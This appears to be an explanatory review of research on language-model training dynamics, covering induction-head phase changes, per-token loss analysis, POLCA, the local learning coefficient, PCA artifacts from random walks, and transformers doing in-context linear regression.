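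The loss vectors also contain differences that the in-context learning score doesn't show. After the phase change, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted tokens better throughout the text, but it gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, so the advantage was removed when one token's loss was subtracted from another's to calculate the score. Olsson and colleagues also warn that the mechanism behind in-context learning could change late in training while the score stays constant.

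### Tying the change to particular heads

Two events can coincide without one causing the other, so the researchers compared the phase change with the effect of removing individual heads. They subtracted the loss vector at the start of the phase change from the one at the end, which gave 10,000 changes in loss. They then scaled this vector of changes to length one. The result, called the before-and-after vector, records which losses rose and fell, and in what proportions.

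They then removed a head from a checkpoint, ran the probe set again and recorded the resulting 10,000 changes in loss. The dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far removing the head moves the losses in the direction of the phase change. A negative value means removing the head partly reverses the phase change.

An invented example with three tokens shows why the separate losses matter.

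| Change in loss | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the phase change | −2 | −1 | +2 | −0.33 | |
| On removing head X | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.17 | −1.5 |
| On removing head Y | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.67 | 0 |

Removing head X undoes the phase change, making the first two tokens harder to predict and the third easier. Removing head Y does not undo it but raises the average loss four times as much, so someone comparing only average losses would have picked the wrong head.

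In the experiments, the dot product was negative for induction heads. The researchers removed heads more than 50,000 times, counting each head at each checkpoint, but only in the small models because of the compute required. They kept the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed, so removing a head changed the information that later heads passed on but not which tokens those heads attended to. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The researchers consider the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive, because removing a head can also disrupt the MLP layers that use its output.

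Some heads did not fit the pattern. For example, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, but removing it also resembled reversing the phase change. The dot product uses a before-and-after vector scaled to length one but leaves the other vector unscaled, so a head that affects many predictions can score highly even if most of its effect is unrelated to the phase change. Reporting the angle between the two vectors as well would separate the size of a head's effect from its direction.

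Researchers can also use losses to test a proposed mechanism. In a comment published with the study by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described replacing heads' attention with simple rules in two-layer attention-only models. Removing a head raises the loss, and the test measured how much of that rise each rule prevented. For the head that records the previous token, attending exactly to that token prevented 99% of the rise. For the induction head, a basic induction rule prevented about 65%, and extending the rule to also match patterns of two preceding tokens prevented another 10%.

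### Where the probability went after "Mrs"

Olsson and colleagues illustrated the phase change by comparing a model's losses on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel before and after the change. Most of the differences were at tokens that occur more than once. The last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, because the name had already appeared. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, as both earlier uses of "Mrs" in the passage were followed by "Dursley".

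A caption explains that the model now wrongly predicts "D", the first token of "Dursley". An induction head would have exactly this effect, but the loss reflects only the probability of "Potter". The invented predictions below treat "Potter" as one token and show two ways the same rise in loss could occur.

| Prediction after "Mrs" | "Potter" | "D" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the phase change | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
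| After, if the model copies | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.398 |
| After, if it does not | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.948 |

The loss on "Potter" rises by 1.61 nats in both cases, so it shows the harm but does not distinguish between them. If the proportions among the other tokens stay the same, the KL divergence of the earlier prediction from the later one is 0.70 nats with copying and 0.008 without.

Other losses in the passage provide indirect evidence. "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" four times, and each time the loss gives the probability of "D". A fall in loss at the second "Mrs Dursley" would show that the model had become more likely to repeat the name in a similar context. The researchers' general observation that repeated sequences became easier to predict supports this reading. They call the passage an anecdote and rely on removing heads for systematic evidence.

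A direct test would need only one more number at each position, the probability of the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token. This number takes little storage, but researchers would have to suspect copying beforehand to know to record it. Full distributions would let them test for copying afterwards. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the distributions for all 2,400 checkpoints of the small models would have taken about 6.3 terabytes, compared with 96 megabytes for the loss vectors.

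Per-token losses were enough to date the phase change, find that one-layer models lacked it, and connect it with particular heads. Full output distributions would have shown directly which wrong tokens the models predicted when copying led to errors.

In a much simpler setting, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, made that kind of direct comparison. They trained small transformers on sequences made of mostly two or three symbols, in which the probability of the next symbol depended only on the current one. Each sequence used its own randomly drawn probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. The best strategy is to count what has followed the current symbol so far. With k symbols, if the current one has occurred N times before and symbol j followed it c times, the estimated probability of j is

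(c + 1) / (N + k).

Suppose there are three symbols, and A has been followed by B five times, by C twice and never by A. After the next A, the estimated probabilities of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A simpler strategy is to ignore the current symbol and use how often each symbol has occurred overall.

Edelman and colleagues measured how far the model's output distribution was from the predictions of each of three strategies throughout training. The model's predictions were closest first to uniform, then to those based on overall symbol frequencies, and finally to those based on what had followed the current symbol. The loss fell quickly between these phases, so a loss curve could have shown when they occurred, but identifying the middle phase as frequency counting required comparing the predictions themselves.

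That identification led the researchers to train on sequences whose overall frequencies gave no useful information. The model then learned the best strategy faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence, so the simpler strategy seems to have delayed learning of the better one. Ordinary text has no comparably short list of candidate strategies, so the same method would be harder to apply to the Harry Potter passage.

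### Splitting the loss by direction in weight space

Researchers can also get more detail from losses without storing distributions. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways during training, assuming that such tokens depend on the same skill. They did this first with ordinary loss curves, then with POLCA, which splits each change in loss according to how the weights moved.

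Between two checkpoints, the weights move some distance along each of many directions. A small movement along one direction changes a token's loss by approximately the distance times the slope of the loss along that direction. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, and a token's loss has a slope of −5 along one and +4 along the other. The contributions are −0.5 and +0.4, so the recorded loss falls by only 0.1. POLCA calculates these contributions with a small correction for curvature and sums them over training to produce a separate curve for each token and direction.

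The choice of directions matters because a large model has millions of them. At regular intervals in training, the researchers selected the direction at right angles to their earlier ones along which the average loss curved most sharply. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over the whole run.

They tested the method on a nine-million-parameter model that added pairs of three-digit numbers. The probe set had 1,250 sums with four output digits each, making 5,000 tokens. They checked whether any cluster consisted mainly of digits that require carrying a one from the column to the right. They also counted clusters with a late breakthrough, meaning that the curves' point of greatest acceleration came, on average, after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had levelled off.

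| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss between checkpoints | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position, but not by whether they needed a carry. With random digits, the tens digit needs a carry 45% of the time and the hundreds digit just under 50%, so a cluster with 51.4% carries is hardly better than chance. The best POLCA cluster was almost entirely carries and contained 74% of the carries that the clustering program had not set aside as outliers.

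Random directions also worked well for finding carries, so much of the gain came from splitting the loss, whatever the directions. Few late breakthroughs appeared along random directions, so finding those depended much more on the choice of directions. The 35.5% does not measure how much the model learned late in training, because every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however small, and the test required no minimum acceleration. For each direction, the researchers also excluded tokens whose loss rose along it, on average 2,361 of the 5,000.

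They repeated the analysis on a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another of commas after a parenthetical phrase. Clustering the ordinary losses produced only two groups: the filler tokens that pad short texts, and the later parts of nouns split across several tokens.

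That result seems to conflict with the findings of Wang and colleagues, who saw sudden drops in the ordinary losses of single tokens throughout training. Their model trained on far more text than the Wikipedia model's roughly 115 million tokens, so it had more time for late learning. They also examined each token separately, while clustering finds only patterns that many tokens share. Fewer tokens have losses that drop late in training, so the clustering program may have treated those tokens as outliers.

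Wang and colleagues accounted for the shape of the average loss curve using only per-token losses. They sorted tokens into 40 groups by when their losses dropped and found that the drops had much the same shape in every group. Combining this shared shape with the number of tokens whose losses dropped at each time closely reproduced the slope of the average loss. They then gave more weight to training texts whose tokens tended to be learned during a chosen part of training, and validation loss fell 11% faster. However, their fitted curve allows each token only one drop, so a token that depends on two skills learned at different times still gets a single learning time. POLCA's separate curves are most useful for such tokens.

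POLCA avoids storing distributions, but it can't be applied later to saved losses alone because it needs the weights and the gradient of each token's loss at closely spaced checkpoints, every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment. The researchers expect finding directions and saving so many checkpoints to be the main obstacles with larger models.

POLCA, like the loss it splits, does not show how probability moves among the wrong tokens. In the Harry Potter passage, it could test whether the loss on "Mrs Potter" rose along the same directions that lowered the loss on repeated names. If so, the copying explanation would be stronger, but the result would not show that "D" gained the probability.

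### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before induction heads appear depends heavily on how the training is set up. They trained models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences processed before each update to the weights) and context sizes (the length of each sequence). They detected induction heads by prefix matching and took the start of the rise in the best head's score as the emergence point. The number of updates needed was approximately

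U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), where T ≈ 574,000,

B is the batch size and C is the context size. Model size made no significant difference. Since each update uses B × C tokens, the number of training tokens is T × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

With contexts of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 reduces the predicted number of updates before induction heads emerge from about 2,800 to 780, but raises the predicted number of tokens from 46 million to 407 million. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed token counts. The researchers repeated six of the setups with three random seeds and got similar emergence points.

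The formula fits the small models of Olsson and colleagues less well. They used about a million tokens per update and contexts of 8,192 tokens, for which the formula predicts that induction heads will emerge at about 370 million tokens, well before the reported 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap may arise because Aoyama and colleagues recorded when a head's score began to rise, while Olsson and colleagues marked the interval in which in-context learning improved. The slow increase in learning rate may also have delayed the heads, and the contexts are longer than those used to fit the formula.

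Induction heads form only if copying from earlier text helps enough in predicting the next token. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a pattern [A][B] … [A] occurred and how often B then followed. When the second A made up 10% of tokens, induction heads formed if B followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. If B followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, however common the pattern was. Models trained on natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer also did not develop them, perhaps because such short passages contain too few repetitions.

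Forming induction heads after fewer updates did not always lead to a better model. With the total amount of training text fixed, increasing the batch size up to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final validation loss. Beyond 64, the heads formed slightly earlier still, but the final loss rose. Induction heads also may not account for every kind of in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that a different set of heads was responsible for learning tasks from a few examples in the prompt.

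The measured time of the change also depends on which metric researchers compute from the output distribution. On repeated random tokens, Aoyama and colleagues recorded how often the model ranked the correct token first, as well as that token's average rank. The average rank improved slightly earlier, because the correct token can climb from 50,257th place to second without becoming the top prediction. Per-token losses would not have been enough to calculate the rank, which requires comparing the correct token's score with all the others.

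Many published training runs have no checkpoints early enough to show the phase change. Aoyama and colleagues found only one suitable public model family, Pythia, for their tests on existing models. The OLMo models they considered had their first checkpoint after about 4 billion tokens, when the induction heads had probably already formed.

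## Essential dynamics of a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained their own language model, with about three million parameters, instead of relying on published checkpoints. They saved it every 10 steps, for a total of 5,000 checkpoints from a single run. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. It handled texts of up to 1,024 tokens and had a vocabulary of only 5,000. Training lasted 50,000 steps of 100 texts each, about 5 billion tokens, at a constant learning rate. The turn that Olsson and colleagues had seen partly overlapped with a period of rising learning rate, and keeping the rate constant removes that possible cause.

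The researchers wanted to find the stages of training without deciding in advance what to look for. Their version of trajectory PCA is called essential dynamics, a name taken from studies of how proteins move.

### One raw score per position

The language model's vector held only one logit for each of the 10,000 positions in the probe set. The appendix describing this vector does not specify which of the 5,000 logits at each position the researchers kept, but the rest of the paper suggests it was the logit of the true next token. When they interpret the results, they sort positions by the next token and discuss whether the values raise or suppress correct continuations. A figure comparing checkpoints also colours each token by the change in the logit of the true next token.

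The true-token logit is neither a loss nor a distribution. Since the loss is log Z − zₜ,

change in true-token logit = change in log Z − change in loss.

A path drawn from these logits therefore mixes the two changes on the right. The table shows how far the loss and the true-token logit can diverge with three tokens, the first of which is correct.

| Logits | Probabilities | Loss | True-token logit |
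|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41 | 5 |
| 2, −1, −2 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.07 | 2 |

From the first row to the second, the logit for the true next token rises by 3, but the predictions do not change. From the first row to the third, that logit stays the same, but most of the loss disappears. Neither change fits the caption of the coloured figure, which equates a higher logit for the true next token with improved performance.

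Much early learning could resemble the third row, because a model can improve a great deal by ruling out wrong tokens. If a model starts by giving all 5,000 tokens the same probability and then pushes 4,500 wrong ones close to zero, its loss falls by 2.3 nats, even if the true token's logit doesn't change.

The model's published score on the first component fell from 109 near step 7,000 to −31 near step 17,700. Over 10,000 positions, that change of 140 implies a root-mean-square change of at least 1.4 per logit. The average loss fell by only 0.58 nats over roughly the same steps. The difference may be because individual losses rose and fell by much more than their average, or because log Z changed. Recording log Z as well, which adds one number per position, would have distinguished between these explanations and provided the losses.

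Storing the complete output would also have been feasible for a model this small. It would have taken 200 megabytes per checkpoint, or 100 gigabytes for 500 checkpoints.

### Stages from the local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues used a different measurement, the local learning coefficient (LLC), to divide training into stages. The LLC is lower when more of the possible small changes to a network's weights hardly affect its loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights that are near a minimum of the loss and whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the LLC.

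If the loss near the minimum is w₁² + w₂², each weight contributes ½ and the LLC is 1. If the loss does not depend on w₂, the LLC is ½. If the loss is w₁² + w₂⁴, it is nearly flat in the w₂ direction, so w₂ contributes ¼ and the LLC is ¾. The researchers also treat the LLC as a measure of a model's complexity, since a model that uses its weights less has a lower LLC.

The researchers estimated the LLC by starting from a checkpoint's weights, taking many small random steps that favoured low loss and stayed close to the start, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They admit that this goes beyond what the theory justifies, because the theory covers only minima of the loss and a model partway through training is not at one. They placed stage boundaries wherever the LLC curve levelled off, but they still had to choose how much to smooth the curve and how flat a plateau had to be.

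| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What the model developed | Nearby form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions based on the current token | none |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | step 7,000 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | The beginnings of previous-token heads | none |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning | step 17,700 |
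| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found | not analysed |

The last column lists "forms", the features that essential dynamics is meant to detect. They lie 500 and 700 steps after two of the four stage boundaries. The LLC estimates do not use the logits on the probe set, so this agreement is some evidence that both methods respond to the same events. But essential dynamics found no form at the end of LM1, the stage in which the loss fell most, or between LM3 and LM4.

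The spacing of the checkpoints may be part of the reason. If they are evenly spaced over the run, 1.8% of them fall in LM1 and 66% in LM5. A stage with as few checkpoints as LM1 has little influence on the components unless the model moves very far during it.

### Vertices and forms

The first three components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance in the recorded logits. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the path in this three-dimensional space and examined how it bent in the two-dimensional plot of each pair of components.

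The osculating circle at a point on a bending curve is the circle that fits the curve most closely there. It is small where the curve bends sharply and large where the curve is almost straight. At a vertex, such as the tip of a parabola, the bending reaches a maximum or minimum, and the circle fits unusually well.

The paper's example is the curve y = 1 − x², which has a vertex at its top. The osculating circle there has a radius of ½ and its centre at (0, ½). The squared distance from that centre to a point on the curve is

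x² + (½ − x²)² = ¼ + x⁴.

At x = 0.2, the point is about 0.2 from the top, but its distance from the centre has only grown from 0.5 to 0.5016. For a short time, a point moving along the curve behaves as if it were orbiting the centre.

A form is a point that the model appears to orbit in all three plots. Each plot must have a vertex at the same training step, and the three circle centres must be the projections of a single point in the three-dimensional space. A sharp reversal, called a cusp, also qualifies, as a circle of radius zero. The form lies off the path, so no checkpoint has exactly the outputs it represents. Because the form is a combination of the components, researchers can convert it back into 10,000 values, one for each position in the probe set, and look for a pattern.

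The requirement for all three plots makes the squared distance from the form stationary along each component separately. The researchers show that each score must then either be at a turning point or equal the form's coordinate. Their equations also imply that a score equal to the coordinate must momentarily stop changing, so at an exact form all three scores would stop changing together. The reported forms can only be approximate. Near step 7,000, the model's first score was 109 and the form's first coordinate was 99. Near step 17,700, they were −31 and −21, while the second score and coordinate were both 33.

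Hoogland and colleagues suggest that a form represents a heuristic, a partial solution that is easy to reach on some inputs. In their theoretical example, training quickly moves the model's outputs on those inputs towards the heuristic and slowly improves everything else. The distance to the heuristic eventually stops falling, while the loss continues to fall. This would explain why a landmark in the training path can be invisible in the loss curve.

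The example assumes that the loss is the squared distance between the network's outputs and the right answers, as in the paper's regression models. Bends in the path through function space are then directly related to the shape of the loss. A language model has no correct value for its true-token logit, and the distance between two lists of these logits has no fixed relation to the difference in loss. The theory gives a reason to look for forms in a language model, but it does not predict that the recorded logits will contain them.

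### Word endings and repeated text

To interpret the form near step 7,000, the researchers looked at its most extreme values. Most of the positions more than one standard deviation above the mean were at the end of a word, where the next token began with a space, such as "the" after "that". Most of those more than one standard deviation below the mean were in the middle of a word, such as the position before the final "a" of "Europa". The researchers informally read the form as a heuristic for keeping words short. This heuristic need not prevent the model from learning longer words, since the rest of the training signal raises many of the correct continuations at the same time.

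The circles contributed little to this interpretation. The form's coordinates on the three components were 99, −5 and 14, so the first component accounts for about 98% of its squared length. The similarity between the form and the first component is also noted in the paper. Listing the positions with the largest loadings on the first component would have suggested nearly the same heuristic.

The recorded logits are not enough to show that the model was predicting short words. A low value before the "a" of "Europa" could mean either that the model favoured starting a new word or that all 5,000 logits were low in that context, which would leave the prediction unchanged. Losses would rule out the second possibility. To test the heuristic itself, researchers would need the probabilities of other tokens. With the full distribution, they could add up the probability of every token that begins with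 a space and see whether the total was too high where the word continued.

The form near step 17,700 appears at about the time the induction heads finished developing, and many of its high values are consistent with those heads. Among positions where its value was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, repeated pairs of tokens were more common than in the probe set as a whole. In one text about a space mission, "Europa" appears twice, 56 tokens apart, and the form has a high value for "p" after the second "Euro". The form combines three components, with coordinates −21, 33 and 30, and the researchers found that it picked out repeated pairs differently from the second component.

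Some of the form's most negative values were also at repeated pairs. In the first five examples listed, the symbol for an unreadable character follows itself. If the form simply represented a tendency to copy, these values should have been high. It separates repeated text from other text, but not in a single direction. The losses at those positions would show whether the model had become worse at predicting the repeated symbol or had only given it a lower raw score.

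Hoogland and colleagues also coloured the Harry Potter passage that Olsson and colleagues had used, this time by changes in the true-token logit over LM3 and LM4. When the name "Dursley" was repeated, its later parts again stood out. This agreement suggests that shifts in log Z did not hide the effect of copying there, but it comes from a single passage, and the colours do not show how much of each change came from log Z.

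### Turning points in a random walk

PCA can produce smooth, regular turns from data with no stages. Hoogland and colleagues cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) and Shinn (2023), who demonstrated this for random walks, in which every step goes in a new random direction. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* illustrates the effect by plotting random walks on their first two principal components. A walk in 5 dimensions still looks random, but one in 500 dimensions appears to move steadily from left to right while going down and then up.

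The effect comes from the distances between the points, which determine the shape of a PCA plot. Random steps in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two points on the walk is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, by Pythagoras's theorem. All such walks therefore have nearly the same distances, and their PCA plots show nearly the same curve. The walk's score on component k is proportional to cos(kπs), where s is the fraction of the walk completed, and that component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

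| Component | Share of variance in a long random walk | Share in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 56% |
| Second | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 7% | 7% |

The language model's percentages are therefore close to what a random walk would give. Elsewhere in the paper, Hoogland and colleagues make this kind of comparison for the vectors with which the model represents positions in a text. The first component of those vectors explained 94.2% of the variance, compared with the 61% expected from a random walk. Training was not aimless, since the loss fell by more than 4 nats, but the high explained variance of the training path is no sign of organised development.

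A random walk can also produce a vertex. Since cos(2πs) = 2cos²(πs) − 1, plotting its second score against its first gives a parabola with its vertex halfway through the walk. A turn in this plot alone is therefore weak evidence that the model began to learn something different. Olsson and colleagues had stronger evidence for their interpretation, because the turn coincided with the formation of induction heads and did not appear in ordinary one-layer models.

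In a random walk with equal steps, the turn would come at step 25,000 of 50,000, much later than in either form. But training steps can vary in size, and if a model moves quickly at first and then slows down, a random walk with the same changes of pace will also turn earlier. According to the blog post, walks with momentum or slowly changing step sizes give other distinctive curves, so a path that departs from the standard shape is not necessarily meaningful.

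Hoogland and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They treat the random-walk curves as the null hypothesis and accept that a turning point alone does not show an important event. They also warn against dismissing every curve that looks like a random walk's. Many of their plots of individual scores against time resembled those of a simulated random walk only during parts of training.

The researchers' main safeguard is to require that features appear simultaneously in all three plots. This excludes the simplest false alarm, which occurs halfway through an ideal random walk. At that point, the plot of the first and third components is momentarily straight, so it has no vertex to match the one in the plot of the first and second. It is harder to judge how well the safeguard works for real paths, which are noisy, and for forms that match only approximately. They simulated a random walk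 to compare its scores, but did not report how many forms their method would find in it.

They separately tested whether smoothing had created the forms by measuring the squared distance from each checkpoint's unsmoothed outputs to each form. The resulting curves had flat bottoms, as the definition requires. The distance stayed nearly constant from about step 6,500 to 10,000 for the word-ending form, and from about 17,500 to 25,000 for the one associated with repeated text. This makes smoothing an unlikely explanation for the forms, but it does not determine whether the orbit reflects learning or PCA's general tendency to produce curves.

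The spacing of checkpoints can also create apparent features in a curve. With too few checkpoints, a gradual bend looks like a sharp corner, and Hoogland and colleagues give this as the reason their curve differs from Olsson and colleagues' curve. Saving checkpoints at increasing intervals uses less storage but leaves fewer of them around events late in training, where gradual changes can also look sharp.

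A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* partly defends turning points, arguing that when a process has stages, PCA tends to make the first component a "developmental clock", and the second component turns at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had started but not finished a proof, and advised readers to treat the idea with caution. Even if it is right, the clock could be measuring how fast the outputs were changing rather than which abilities the model was acquiring.

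Another commenter proposes shuffling the data to destroy its correlations and repeating the PCA. This would show that the data are not independent noise, but it could not rule out a random walk, whose successive points are also correlated. A better control would keep the real changes between successive checkpoints in their original order and reverse each one with probability one half. This preserves the size and timing of every change while removing any sustained direction. If the method rarely found forms in many paths altered this way, the forms in the real path would be much more convincing.

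### The revised paper

The February 2025 version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), drops essential dynamics from the main text. It keeps the five stages but bases them on the LLC alone. It also reports five runs of the language model with different initial weights and orders of training data. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs, and LM5 divided further in three. Repeated runs therefore support the stage boundaries, but the two forms come only from the original run.

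In its discussion of earlier research, the first version presented the LLC and essential dynamics together as ways to measure features of the loss landscape that simple visualisations miss. In the revision, Hoogland and colleagues say this only of the LLC, and they cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying the landscape with dimensionality reduction.

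## In-context linear regression: predictions against squared errors

Hoogland and colleagues also trained small transformers on linear regression, where each prediction is a single number instead of thousands of logits. This makes it much easier to compare what we can learn from predictions and from losses.

Each sequence has a hidden list of D coefficients, t, which the researchers call the task. The model reads inputs x₁, x₂, …, each a list of D random numbers, and after each input it sees the output

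yₖ = t · xₖ + noise,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Before seeing each output, the model predicts it from the current input and the earlier pairs. If D is 1 and the hidden coefficient is 3, the first pairs might be (1, 3.1) and (2, 5.8), and a good prediction for an input of 4 would be about 12. The weights stay fixed while the model reads a sequence, so it has to work out the coefficients from the examples.

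### One number for a whole distribution

Training minimises the squared error, (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the prediction. This is equivalent to minimising the log loss if ŷ is the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ². The prediction then determines the whole output distribution, and the KL divergence between two checkpoints at one position is

KL = (ŷ − ŷ′)² / (2σ²).

Hoogland and colleagues used a noise variance of 0.125, which makes the KL divergence four times the squared difference between predictions, so predictions 0.5 apart differ by one nat. Over a whole probe set, the total KL divergence is proportional to the squared straight-line distance between the two prediction vectors. PCA on the predictions therefore uses exactly the distances between the full distributions, which is not true of any of the scales for language models. A different σ² would rescale every distance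 equally and leave the shape of the path unchanged.

The fixed variance is a convention. Before the model has seen any examples, the four coefficients could take almost any value, and the true variance of the output averages about 4.1. The model has no output for this extra uncertainty, so its prediction is still the only thing to record.

Squared error measures the size of a mistake but not its direction. If the target is 2, predictions of 1 and 3 both have a loss of 1, although they are 16 nats apart. The loss still leaves out much less information about the output than it does in a language model, because only two predictions are compatible with each loss. A second target for the same context would show which of the two the model made. For example, if the loss is 1 against a target of 2 and 2.25 against a target of 2.5, the prediction must be 1.

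Recording the signed error, ŷ − y, avoids the problem and takes no more space than the loss. The target is the same at every checkpoint, so centring the columns removes it. PCA on the signed errors therefore gives the same path as PCA on the predictions.

Squaring also changes how much each position counts. If a prediction moves from 1 to 1.5, the loss falls by 0.75 when the target is 2 and by 3.75 when the target is 5, but the KL divergence between the two predictions is one nat in both cases. PCA on the losses would give extra weight to positions where the model is far off.

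Averaging the losses discards much more information. The average squared error depends only on the distance between the prediction and target vectors. Checkpoints with the same average loss therefore have prediction vectors on the same sphere around the target vector, possibly on opposite sides.

### Late stages with little change in loss

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 52,000 parameters for 500,000 steps on sequences of eight pairs, with four new random coefficients for each sequence. They used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide training into stages, as they had for the language model.

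| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What changed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learned to predict roughly zero | step 2,500 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples | step 34,500 |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It began to specialise in typical inputs | step 106,100 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | It specialised further | step 168,900 |
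| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Little | not analysed |

The stages came in the same order in five runs. The forms, which are the points that the path seems to orbit, match the stage boundaries only loosely. The third form comes 20,000 steps before the end of LR3, and the fourth falls well inside LR4.

The first three principal components explained 65%, 8% and 5% of the variance in all the network's outputs. The network outputs five numbers at each of 16 tokens, or 80 per sequence, and only eight of these are predictions. Training ignores the other 72, but the PCA included them. They can drift without affecting the loss, just as adding the same constant to all of a language model's logits doesn't affect its loss, so it is unclear how much of the path reflects changes in the predictions.

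In LR3 and LR4, the loss on ordinary sequences fell by only 0.07 and 0.05, while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Between about 75,000 and 130,000 steps, its errors grew on inputs with more than roughly three times the variance of the training inputs, but it kept improving on sequences with unusually large coefficients.

Squared errors were enough to detect this decline, but only because the researchers tested large inputs. Even the predictions could not have shown it on ordinary inputs alone. The average size of the predictions also showed that, for the most extreme inputs (g above about 30), predictions moved towards zero until about step 80,000 and then away from it.

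### Two known solutions

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression sequences whose coefficients came from a fixed list of M tasks. A model can then predict in two sensible ways, both with exact formulas.

Ridge regression ignores the list. It estimates the coefficients as

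t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y contains their outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is a least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero. It has the lowest expected error when every sequence has new coefficients from a standard normal distribution.

The discrete minimum mean squared error estimator (dMMSE) takes a weighted average of the M training tasks. The weight of task m is proportional to exp(−Eₘ/(2σ²)), where Eₘ is that task's total squared error on the examples so far. dMMSE has the lowest expected error on the training tasks but does badly on tasks far from all of them.

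Suppose there is one coefficient, the list contains 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.125. After a single example with input 1 and output 0.7, ridge estimates the coefficient as 0.62. dMMSE puts almost all its weight on the listed coefficient 1 and estimates 1.00. For a next input of 2, they predict 1.24 and 2.00, which are 2.28 nats apart. If the output is 1.62, halfway between them, both have a squared error of 0.14, so the loss at that position doesn't distinguish them.

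Raventós and colleagues measured the average squared difference between a transformer's predictions and those of each formula, in effect using the formulas as fixed reference points in function space. Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks performed like dMMSE. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training brought transformers closer to ridge, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss.

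In a smaller model with a lower threshold, the distance to ridge fell throughout training when the number of tasks, M, was above the threshold. When M was below it, the distance fell and then rose as the model approached dMMSE. The step at which the distance was smallest grew roughly as M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled the number of steps before the distance began to rise.

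### A turn from ridge to dMMSE

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this detour, which they call transient ridge, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained 23 transformers on different numbers of tasks, from 1 to 32,768, and a 24th on an unlimited number. Each task had eight coefficients, and each sequence had 16 pairs. The task lists were nested, so every model's training data included the first task, called the root task.

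They used 512 new sequences from the root task as the probe set, which gave 8,192 predictions per checkpoint. They left out the untrained outputs, which the earlier regression experiment had included. They stacked 2,203 checkpoints from each of the 24 runs into one matrix and ran PCA on it. They added ridge and the dMMSE solution for each list to the plot afterwards, so these reference points did not influence the axes.

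| Tasks in training | Path | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Straight or nearly straight to dMMSE | Near dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge, then a turn | Near dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Towards ridge, then a partial turn | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Straight to ridge | Near ridge |

The turn appeared on the second component and coincided with a change in the loss on new tasks. With 16 to 128 training tasks, this loss fell towards ridge's and then rose to dMMSE's. It reached its minimum at about step 2,600 of 150,000 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128.

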